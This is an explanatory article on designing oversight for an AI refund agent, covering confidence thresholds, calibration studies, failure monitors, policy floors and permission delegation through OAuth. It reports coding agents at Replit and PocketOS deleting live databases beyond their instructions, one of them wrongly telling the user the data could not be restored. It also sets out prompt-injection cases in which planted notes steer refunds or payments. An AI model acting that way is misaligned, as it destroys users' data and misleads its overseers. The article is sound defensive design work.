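For an agent that takes several steps, the past cases used to set the threshold should be whole tasks. A mistaken order lookup can lead to a mistaken refund, so the steps of one conversation aren't exchangeable. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore combine the risk scores of all the steps in a run and set the threshold on the result. Similarly, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses a robot's threshold for calling an expert by running complete tasks. Opoku and Banahene also note that a rule that sends everything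 to a person is safe but useless. They find all the thresholds that meet the target, then choose among them by weighing errors against interruptions.

### When the cases change

The shop's 999 past requests reflect the customers, products and agent it had then. A new model, a faulty batch of headphones or a change to the lookup tool can make the next thousand requests different. Suppose fraudsters discover a story that the agent always believes. Their requests get low risk scores, and the past cases contain nothing like them, so every one passes the threshold. Attackers choose requests that will succeed, so their requests don't resemble a random sample of past ones.

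Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another to test the effect of a change in the data. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. The new datasets were much harder, with overall error rates of 40% or more, so only a threshold that handed most cases to people could have worked. When the threshold was adjusted as results came in, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 trials. A stricter monitor, which acted only when its running record could still support the target, never exceeded it. But that monitor must be told the right answer in every case, including those it hands over. The shop's employees would supply the answers for escalated requests, but the shop would also have to check the refunds that the agent paid automatically, which would take away much of the saving.

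### When a fixed rule should override the score

Some mistakes cost so much that no realistic confidence score could justify letting the system act alone. If wrongly deleting the customer database would cost $1 million and a review costs $5, the threshold is 99.9995%. Under the conformal formula, the lowest error rate that *n* past cases can support is 1/(*n* + 1), so the shop would need about 200,000 past deletions, all of them correct, to set that threshold. It should instead require a person's approval for every deletion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends human review for irreversible, high-impact, novel or low-confidence actions, and automatic handling for low-risk, reversible ones.

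Rare but dangerous details within an action raise the same problem. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets separate thresholds for different parts of a tool call, such as the text of an email and the account that receives a payment. For passwords and other credentials, it had at most 22 past examples, so the lowest error rate it could certify was about 4%. An average can also hide a complete failure. In one test with a 10% target, only 2.9% of all fields were wrong, but the system let through every recipient or account that an attacker had tampered with. The shop can avoid the problem with a fixed rule that refunds go only to the original means of payment.

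A confidence score is also unnecessary where software can look up the answer, such as who bought order 1042 and for how much. The refund service should therefore apply its fixed rules on ownership, price and the $500 cap before comparing the agent's confidence with 1 − 5/*a*.

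## Can an AI agent's confidence be relied on?

The shop pays a refund of *a* dollars without review if the agent's confidence is at least 1 − 5/*a*. Language models don't give a confidence figure by default, so the shop has to either ask the model for one or calculate one. The method it chooses affects how easily an attacker or an ordinary misunderstanding can distort the figure.

### Four sources of a score

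The simplest method is for the shop to tell the agent to end each proposed refund with the probability, from 0 to 100, that the refund is right. This works with any model and adds one line of output. But a forged note that misleads the model will usually raise this figure too, and the note can include an instruction to write a particular number.

Software can instead use token probabilities. For each word fragment it writes, the model computes how likely every possible fragment is, and a low probability for the "50" in a $50 refund would suggest doubt. An attacker can't dictate this number, but the text in the prompt still influences it. For example, a note saying that management approved $5,000 makes "5000" a likely continuation. Token probabilities also mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out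 that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but a model divides its probability between them. Companies that sell closed models also often withhold token probabilities.

The shop could also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, since a model that is guessing tends to give different answers. However, the forged note is in the prompt every time, so ten misled answers can all agree. Taking ten samples at each of 20 steps also requires 200 calls to the model instead of 20. The shop can compare only proposed actions, because repeating a whole run would pay the refund again.

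Finally, a separate predictor, trained on past cases, can score the refund. The forged note can still affect the score if the predictor's input includes the conversation. If the predictor uses only the shop's own records, such as the age of the account, earlier refunds and the courier's delivery scan, nothing the customer types today can change the score, even a good explanation. Lin and colleagues list confidence scores that hold up under attack as an open problem in the field.

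### Eight models decide when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models. Their four main tasks used records of real human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The model first predicted the decision. It then received its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or pass the case to a person.

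In the main condition, the prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with different figures to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

| Model | Released | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 53% |
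| GPT-5-nano | August 2025 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Early 2026 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Early 2026 | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | January 2025 | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Above 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | Above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if the hint gave an accuracy of 100%.

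The prompt didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself, but each implies a particular cost for mistakes. If a review costs $5, a threshold of 53% makes sense when a wrong refund costs about $11, and a threshold of 91% when it costs about $56. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano together, but a shop that swapped one for the other to save money would change its refund policy without noticing. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. Stronger models have since replaced most of these eight, so a shop would have to measure its own model's threshold and repeat the measurement after every upgrade.

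DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model escalated as often without the hint as it did with a hint of 90%, they recorded its self-estimate as 90%. They compared these estimates with actual accuracy for 304 combinations of a model and a condition, such as applicants with high credit scores. The model was overconfident in 201 of them (66%).

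Averages hid some of the worst errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true figure of 78%. But in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. A shop that checked only the average would conclude that the model was well calibrated. If the agent underestimates its accuracy on claims about broken headphones and overestimates it on claims about missing parcels, the shop will pay for needless reviews of the first and wrong refunds on the second.

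### What improves the decision

Some models made better choices when told how bad a wrong answer was compared with escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often each model made the better choice. At that ratio, a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident in its answer.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
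|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62% | 65% |
| With the cost statement | 64% | 76% |
| With more reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| With both | 79% | 87% |

Reasoning alone helped Qwen little because the model predicted more accurately but also escalated less often. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini made the more expensive choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B (training it further on examples) nearly eliminated the errors, including on the film task, which was not in its training data. The examples showed each step of the calculation: read the accuracy from the hint, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeds 1.

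When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy hint, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. Its score fell from 100% to about 84% on the two tasks they tested. That average covers cost ratios from 2 to 50, and at the extremes the right choice hardly depends on the exact accuracy. At a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy does matter, the model chose correctly only 48–68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

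The fine-tuning therefore taught the model a calculation that the refund service can do in one line of code. The shop needs the probability to use in that calculation, and real refunds don't come with a hint that provides it.

### Search tools and code

Connecting a model to tools changes its confidence, and whether confidence rises or falls may depend on the tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024: one without tools, one instructed to use a tool, and one trained to use it. They averaged the confidence each version stated on questions that all three got wrong.

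With web search, the model became more confident in its wrong answers. Its average confidence rose from 88% without search to 95% after training with it on one set of factual questions, and from 86% to 97% on another. With a tool for running code, its confidence in wrong answers to mathematics problems fell from 97% to 87% on one set and to 89% on another. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search returns noisy text that can look like support for almost any answer, while code produces a definite result or an error message.

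The experiment didn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. The model was still not well calibrated when it used code, since 87% is very high confidence for answers that are all wrong. Search raised accuracy on the first set of factual questions from 16% to 43%, so the trained agent made fewer mistakes, but its stated confidence gave less warning of those that remained.

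The shop's order lookup is more like search than running code, because it returns text that the agent can misread. If Xuan and colleagues are right, looking up the order may make an agent more confident in a bad refund decision.

Training can reduce the problem. Xuan and colleagues rewarded agents for both correct answers and honest confidence. A correct answer earned at least one point, and more if the stated confidence was high, while a wrong answer earned at most zero, with a larger penalty for higher confidence. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68%, and the improvement carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. The tests didn't include deliberate attempts to raise the agents' confidence.

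### When every step is 95% likely to be right

A refund can take many steps, such as identifying the customer, finding the order, reading the delivery record and working out the amount. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, and a single error makes the task fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent could therefore state its confidence in each step accurately and still fail nearly two in three of these tasks.

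The 36% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In real tasks they aren't, so the figure may be far off. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of tasks, the other 95% succeed. If every task has exactly one wrong step out of 20, the agent is still right on 95% of steps, but no task succeeds. An agent with calibrated 95% confidence in each step could therefore complete anywhere from 0% to 95% of its tasks.

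Lin and colleagues give the formula for two steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes, both succeed with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When errors are positively correlated, they cluster, and multiplying the separate success probabilities of each step underestimates the chance of a run with no wrong step. Lin and colleagues measured this with agents doing simulated household chores in up to 50 steps, counting a step as wrong if it left the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step by then, but the actual share was 62%. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

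Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can err in the other direction. In a separate test with chains of four questions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 16–20 points for single answers. The gap grew to 36–53 points for the product of the four confidences, mostly because the overconfidence in each answer compounded.

### Confidence late in a long task

A shop could avoid multiplying by asking the agent, at every step, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues did this with four models. The table gives the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive figure means overconfidence.

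| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024), research questions, up to 6 steps | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), the same questions | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026), household chores, up to 50 steps | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024), the same chores | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in a task. On the chores, successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going at step 45 are about to fail, but the agents' forecasts didn't fall to match. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts, but it was worse calibrated overall than Qwen2.5 even though it answered more of the questions correctly (72% against 66%). A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily give more reliable confidence estimates.

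Pooling all the steps hides the problem, because underconfidence early on cancels out overconfidence later. The shop should therefore compare confidence with results separately for short and long conversations. It could also set a fixed limit, such as passing any refund to an employee after 15 tool calls.

The number of steps an agent has taken can predict success better than the agent's own confidence. Researchers often measure how well a score separates successes from failures with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On the household chores, a formula using only the step count reached about 0.76 for both models. Qwen3.5-9B's own forecasts reached 0.53, and Llama's reached 0.29, which means that Llama's higher confidence tended to go with failure. On the research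 questions, however, Gemini's forecasts separated successes from failures better than the step count did.

Adjusting a confidence score to match past results doesn't fix poor ranking. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated Llama's forecasts, the adjusted score was close to 11% at every step of every run. That was almost exactly the actual success rate, but the score couldn't be used to tell which runs would succeed.

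The warnings also came late. In runs with a wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama, and at that step both models' stated confidence in the action was about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. But it finished the task in only 8–10% of them, because the repair had used up too many of its steps.

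### Predicting a failure and preventing it

Even if the shop finds a predictor that reliably spots failing conversations, acting on its warnings can make results worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues trained a small model to monitor other agents and predict failure (*The Intervention Paradox*, February 2026). Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks that weren't in its training data. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's input.

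On a set of research questions, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without interventions and at most 38.5% of the time with them. GLM-4.7's success rate at best stayed the same with interventions, and Qwen-3-8B's fell by at least two percentage points. On household chores, warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Interventions rescue some runs that would have failed, but they also derail some that would have succeeded. If an agent fails a share *p* of its tasks, and interventions rescue a share *r* of those failures and derail a share *d* of the successes, the success rate changes by

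*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

The change is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). Suppose the shop's agent handles 90% of refunds correctly, and warnings would rescue half of its failures but derail a tenth of its successes. The warnings would add 5 percentage points to its success rate and take away 9. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three numbers on about 50 tasks before switching interventions on. Their own such trial, on the household chores, gave *p* = 89%, *r* = 12% and *d* = 56%. With those values of *r* and *d*, interventions should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, which it did.

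These results concern automatic retries and warnings. Passing a refund to an employee works differently because the employee takes over the decision, so the agent doesn't have to handle a correction partway through its task. The same formula applies, but *d* is now the share of good refunds that the employee would wrongly refuse, which should be small. The drawback is that reviewing refunds takes the employee's time.

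### Hard tasks and bad runs

A high AUROC can also mislead, because a predictor can have one without detecting anything about the run in progress. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that labels every attempt at the harder task "likely to fail", without examining the attempt, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Among attempts at the same task, it does no better than chance.

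On 80,000 programming runs, a predictor using only each task's failure rate scored 0.945, as high as the best published predictors. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, predictors given the first few steps scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In one simulation with a fixed computing budget, stopping doubtful runs early was worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Predictions improved later in a run but were worse for stronger models. Across 17 models, the weakest model's failures were the most predictable, while predictions for the two strongest were at or below chance. If that pattern holds, monitors based on an agent's steps will become less useful as agents improve.

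A follow-up from November 2026, Shi and Assunção's *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, used more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It found that predictors trained on the agents' steps added nothing measurable to what could be predicted without those steps, from how hard the task was for other models and how good the model was overall.

Shi and Assunção argue that the right response to a failure depends on its cause. If the task is too hard, the software should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one may succeed. Trying again helps only if the attempt failed by chance. Such failures were common in an older set of repeated runs by two Llama models, where chance variation between attempts accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. But the predictors couldn't identify which failures a retry would fix.

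Both studies mainly concern programming, though Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that task difficulty could inflate AUROC just as much on simulated customer service. Knowing which kinds of task are hard is still useful for escalation. If the agent gets a quarter of missing-parcel claims wrong, the shop should send the expensive ones to employees, even if no score can predict which of two claims the agent will mishandle. But the shop can write that rule directly, based on the kind of claim and the amount, without asking the agent how confident it is.

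### A minimum that no score can lower

Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested a rule of this kind, which they call a floor. Their agent processed new employees at a contact-centre company and chose one of three levels of scrutiny for each: standard, enhanced or human approval. Company policy required human approval for anyone with high data access who was also a manager, an executive or a contractor. Ordinary software worked out the minimum level from the employee's record, and the system then used

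final level = the stricter of the agent's choice and the policy minimum.

The agent also had to state how confident it was, which the system recorded but didn't use to choose the level. If the agent's output was invalid, the system used a fixed rule instead. If several policies applied to one employee, the system applied the strictest one.

The test used 166 synthetic employee profiles, of which 43 required human approval. Without the floor, Qwen2.5, a small model from 2024, sent none of the 43 to a person. It rated them all "enhanced", which reflects some risk but is one level below human approval. Its accuracy at deciding who needed approval was still 74%, because the other 123 profiles didn't need it. Llama 3.1, another small model from 2024, sent all 43 to a person, along with ten profiles that didn't need approval.

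With the floor, all 43 cases went to a person under both models. This was certain in advance, because the same policy defined both the floor and the right answers. The failures without the floor are more informative, but they don't show Qwen2.5 disobeying a rule it had read, because Pacella and colleagues left the policy out of the prompt. Qwen2.5 used its own judgement about when a person should decide, and it differed from the company's in every case that the policy reserved for a person.

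A floor can add reviews but not remove them, so even with one in place, Llama 3.1 still sent eight employees for approval unnecessarily. Pacella and colleagues also exclude prompt injection, false records and mistakes in the policy from their guarantee.

The shop could require an employee to decide every refund that is above $100, goes to an account less than a month old, or is the customer's third or later in a year. The confidence threshold would apply only to the remaining refunds, so it could send more cases to employees but could not exempt any that these rules cover. Someone who forged a note that raised the agent's confidence to 99.9% could then get an automatic refund of at most $100, and only on an account at least a month old with no more than one earlier refund that year.

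Like the refund service's other checks, the floor must use facts from the shop's own records. Those records might not include the kind of claim, because somebody has to read the customer's message to tell whether a parcel is missing or broken. If the agent reads it, a customer can influence which rule applies by wording the message carefully.

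## Whose permissions should an agent act with?

Before the refund service compares any amounts, it checks that the customer owns the order, so it has to know which customer is asking. If the agent logs in to the shop's systems with its own account, every request appears to come from the agent, whichever customer it is serving. The shop could accept that and give the agent's account rights over every order. It could instead let the agent use all the rights of the customer it is serving, or allow only actions permitted by every one of several separate limits.

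### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The problem with giving an agent its own account is older than AI. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

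The code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous when Tymshare granted the licence, because the compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and couldn't specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Having the compiler check file names wouldn't have worked well, since the list of sensitive files kept changing and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats" and open a file on the user's authority alone, but some programs soon needed to choose among more than two sources of authority.

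### One account for every customer

A shared service account puts the refund agent in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. The account can read and refund every order, because the agent may have to help any customer. Suppose a customer asks about order 2077, which belongs to a stranger. The agent calls the lookup tool, and the database returns the stranger's name and address because the account may read every order. The agent then gives them to the customer, who needed only an order number, just as Tymshare's user needed only a file name.

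The shop could tell the agent to check ownership first, but that amounts to having the compiler check file names, and a customer can also persuade a language model to skip the check. Having the agent switch between its own permissions and the customer's is no easier, because a model that reads everything as one stream of text can't reliably tell whose authority a call rests on. The software around the model has to attach the customer's identity to each call.

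Microsoft calls this kind of access "app-only", because the program uses its own identity with no user signed in. It is appropriate for some tasks, such as chasing late parcels overnight. An agent doing this has no customer to act for, so it needs its own account, which the shop can restrict to reading delivery records. The big cloud companies' access systems can already restrict an agent's account to certain tools or services. However, Surapani and colleagues found that with these systems, the service being called receives the agent's identity but not what a human delegated to it.

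### All the rights of the user

Under full inheritance, the agent can do whatever the customer can do and nothing more, so it cannot access order 2077. The shop also doesn't have to write new rules. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) makes the related argument that once a company has decided which documents each employee may read, it can let an employee's assistant inherit those decisions. But the agent also inherits the customer's ability to change the delivery address or close the account, which it doesn't need for a refund. Software developers have much more dangerous permissions, and at least two developers have temporarily lost live data to agents that could use those permissions.

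In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing is supposed to change, and SaaStr says the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only in those instructions. Replit's platform used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

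Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones automatically. Replit's documentation now states that an agent's sessions connect to the development database. This changes the agent's permissions, so it holds however the agent interprets its instructions. SaaStr noted that another fix, a planning-only mode, wouldn't truly enforce a freeze.

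The second case, from April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a mismatched credential during a routine task. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token (which works like a password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and said he had no idea it could also delete volumes. The agent's single request deleted the live database in nine seconds.

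Railway's version agrees on the main points. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but this token covered the whole account, and the steps for creating it didn't make the difference obvious. Railway recovered the data. It also changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its dashboard.

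Neither case involved an attacker or a forged identity. Lemkin and Crane were entitled to delete their own databases, and each agent reached the database with authority that came from its user. Railway's servers handled the agent's request as they would have handled one from a deployment script. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that limiting an agent to its user's rights protects other people's data but not the user's own.

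### The overlap of three limits

Microsoft's identity system uses a narrower rule for programs that act for a signed-in user. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* defines the program's effective permissions as the overlap between what an administrator or user has allowed the program to do and what the signed-in user may do. For example, even if an administrator lets a program update every employee's profile, an ordinary employee can't use it to edit a colleague's.

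The shop can add a third limit for the task at hand:

effective permissions = user's rights ∩ agent's configured rights ∩ task's grant.

The symbol ∩ means keeping only what appears in every set. Suppose the shop has just three orders. The customer placed 1042 and 1043, and a stranger placed 2077. The customer has asked for a refund on 1042.

- User's rights = {read 1042, read 1043, refund 1042, refund 1043, change address}
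- Agent's configured rights = {read 1042, read 1043, read 2077, refund 1042, refund 1043, refund 2077}
- Task's grant = {read 1042, refund 1042}

The user and the agent both have rights to read and refund 1042 and 1043. Of these four rights, the task's grant includes only two, reading and refunding 1042.

| Proposed action | User may? | Agent may? | Task needs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 2077 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
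| Change address | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| Refund 1043 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Refund 1042 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go on to the checks on amount |

Adding a set to the overlap can remove permissions but never create them. If a developer carelessly gives the agent the right to change addresses, the agent still can't use it, because the task's grant doesn't include it. The customer can't gain permissions through the agent either, because the agent can use only permissions the customer already has.

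The rule would have stopped the Replit deletion if the agent's configured rights had left out the live database. It would not have helped PocketOS, because the token identified the account and not the agent, so Railway had only one of the three sets to check. Abdelwahab now recommends that agents connect through Railway's own tool server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and no token stays on disk. An agent can still apply a permitted tool to the wrong one of those projects, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

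The refund service needs access to the shop's payment account, which no customer has. Like the compiler, it is therefore a deputy with two sources of authority. To avoid misusing that access, it uses only the overlap to decide whether to pay, and uses its own authority only to send the money.

### Injected text with the user's rights

Suppose the customer's headphones came from an outside seller, and the lookup tool returns the seller's packing note along with the order. Because a rival supplied order 1043, the seller has hidden a line in the note telling the agent to refund that order too. If the shop checks only the user's rights and the agent's, the refund goes through, because the customer owns order 1043 and the agent is allowed to refund it.

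Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses the user's authority to act on a stranger's text. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a request for payment. The payment service can confirm that the agent's credential is valid, but it can't detect that the instruction to pay came from the email.

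The task's grant blocks the refund on 1043, but not every refund that a planted line might request. If the customer had only asked when the headphones would arrive, a planted line requesting a refund on 1042 would succeed under the grant above. The grant for a delivery question should therefore contain only "read 1042". When the customer has asked for a refund on 1042, a planted line can still affect how much the agent requests, up to the price paid.

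Who writes the grant matters as much as how narrow it is. Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, a system that derives a task's permissions from the user's request in ordinary language, and warn that a manipulated prompt could be used to request more permissions than the user intended. The shop can avoid this by setting the grant before the agent reads anything. If the customer opens the chat by pressing "Return this item" beside order 1042, ordinary software can take the order number and the type of task from the button.

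Hardy's own solution removes the need to name the order at all. A capability is a reference that both identifies a thing and permits its holder to use it. Tymshare's compiler would have held one capability for its statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file couldn't have passed one to the compiler. In the shop, software could give each conversation a refund tool with order 1042 built in and no field for an order number, so the agent couldn't request a refund on 2077 or 1043, whatever it read. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that uses capabilities this way from the user through to the final service.

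Overlaps and capabilities are both limited by treating permissions one at a time. An agent that may read a customer's order history and may also send email can send the history to a stranger, although each permission is reasonable alone. Combined permissions can also reveal too much without anything being sent. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, a location record, emails and contacts could infer a relationship that none of them discloses. Rules like FORGE's, which follow information from one step to the next, can catch the email to the stranger. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined knowledge among the main unsolved problems in the field.

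### What "send mail" leaves out

Most online services control access by other programs through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over the password. The user approves a list of scopes, such as "read files" or "send mail", and an authorization server issues a token that carries them. Ibrahim and Li point out that scopes limit the program but don't define the user's own rights, which the service holding the data still has to check. In the overlap rule, the scopes are therefore the agent's permissions, and the service supplies the user's.

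A "send mail" scope doesn't specify who may receive the mail, what it may contain, which task it is for or who asked for it. It also doesn't limit the number of messages or expire when the task ends. If the shop gives its agent this scope to email one customer a receipt, the agent could use the same token to email that receipt to 50,000 people, or to send the customer's order history to a stranger. A "refund" scope likewise wouldn't specify the order or the amount.

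### Carrying the customer's identity to the refund service

The refund service can apply the overlap rule only if it learns both who the customer is and which agent is calling. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to pass this on:

1. The customer logs in, and the login system issues a token that identifies the customer.
2. The software running the agent sends that token to the authorization server, along with a token that identifies the agent. It also names the service it wants to call and the scope it needs.
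3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this customer.
4. It issues a new token for the refund service alone, which might expire after a minute.

The new token could contain the following:

```
{
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "sub": "customer-318",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "scope": "refund"
}
```

Here "aud" is the service that should accept the token, "sub" is the customer and "act" is the party acting for that customer. The refund service can use "sub" to look up the customer's orders and "act" to look up the agent's configured rights.

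Jones and colleagues call this delegation. They also allow impersonation, in which the new token names only the customer, so the refund service can't distinguish the agent from the customer. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and a short life. But the refund service can't apply a special rule to agents, and its log will attribute the agent's refund requests to the customer.

The two tokens are also not linked after the exchange. If the login system cancels the customer's token, the token it was exchanged for may keep working until it expires, unless the shop builds a way to cancel both. This is a good reason to give the second token a short lifetime.

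Companies don't yet represent agents in a uniform way. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a common format because existing specifications provide the "act" field but no consistent rules for using it across different kinds of token. A shop that runs both the agent and the refund service can choose its own format. A common format matters more when another company's agent asks for the refund, or when the agent passes the job to another agent.

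### Permission for one refund

Neither the scope nor the token above mentions order 1042. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, extend OAuth so that a program can ask for something as specific as a transfer of €45 to a named merchant. Instead of the word "refund", the shop's software could send:

```
{
  "type": "order_refund",
  "actions": ["read", "refund"],
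  "orders": ["1042"],
  "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "50.00" }
}
```

The standard defines "type" and "actions", and the shop adds the other two fields for its own refund service. If a request contains a field that the authorization server doesn't recognise, the server must refuse the request. A misspelt "max_amount" therefore causes an error, whereas a server that ignored unknown fields might issue a grant with no maximum.

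A request that lists several values can still grant more than its writer meant. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of a program that asks to "read" and "write" a customer's "contacts" and "photos". The program receives all four combinations of action and data, even if it needed only to read the contacts and write the photos. Suppose the agent has to read orders 1042 and 1043 to work out which one broke, and then refund 1042. If the shop follows the same convention, a single request that lists both actions and both orders also permits a refund on 1043. Two requests, one to read both orders and one to refund 1042, avoid this.

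The overlap can also be harder to compute than for the small sets above. In some systems, the right to "write" a record includes the right to read it. If an agent's configured rights contain only "read" and the task's grant contains only "write", a program that matches words finds no overlap, although both allow reading. A program can also make the opposite error and treat "admin" as a minor extra if it has no rule that "admin" covers everything. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that no standard method exists for comparing two detailed grants, so each service has to define which of its permissions include others.

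### Rights that nobody can list in advance

The permissions an agent needs to issue a refund are predictable, but those it needs to "find out why this customer is unhappy and fix it" are not. The agent might have to read a courier's report, look up a second order, replace a part or issue store credit, and the permissions it needs at each step depend on what it found in the previous one. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every action an agent may need. They suggest limiting the resources it can reach instead, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. This takes less foresight, because a company knows its documents better than it knows what an agent will try. But the agent can still do the wrong thing to any proposal.

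The shop can also give the agent very few permissions at first and add more as the work requires them, which engineers call just-in-time access. At the start of the conversation, the agent can only read order 1042. When it proposes a refund, the refund service declines because the agent's token doesn't cover one. Under the draft standard *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), the refusal can include the exact permission the agent's software needs to request. The software sends that request to the authorization server, which checks it against the customer's rights and the agent's before issuing a token for that refund only.

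An agent needs some credential before it can ask for others, and if that first one is powerful, the shop effectively has a shared account again. Surapani and colleagues propose a starting credential that proves only which program is running, with the authority to act granted later for a particular request. Somebody who stole the starting credential couldn't pay a refund with it alone, as long as the authorization server also requires proof that a customer is present.

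If the authorization server grants any permission that falls within the customer's and the agent's rights, just-in-time access shortens the period in which a stolen token is useful but doesn't prevent attacks through injected text. The seller's hidden line leads the agent to propose a refund on order 1043, the refund service replies that a permission is required, and the authorization server issues it. Something other than the agent has to confirm that the task requires the new permission, such as the customer or a fixed rule that allows one refund per conversation on the order the customer selected.

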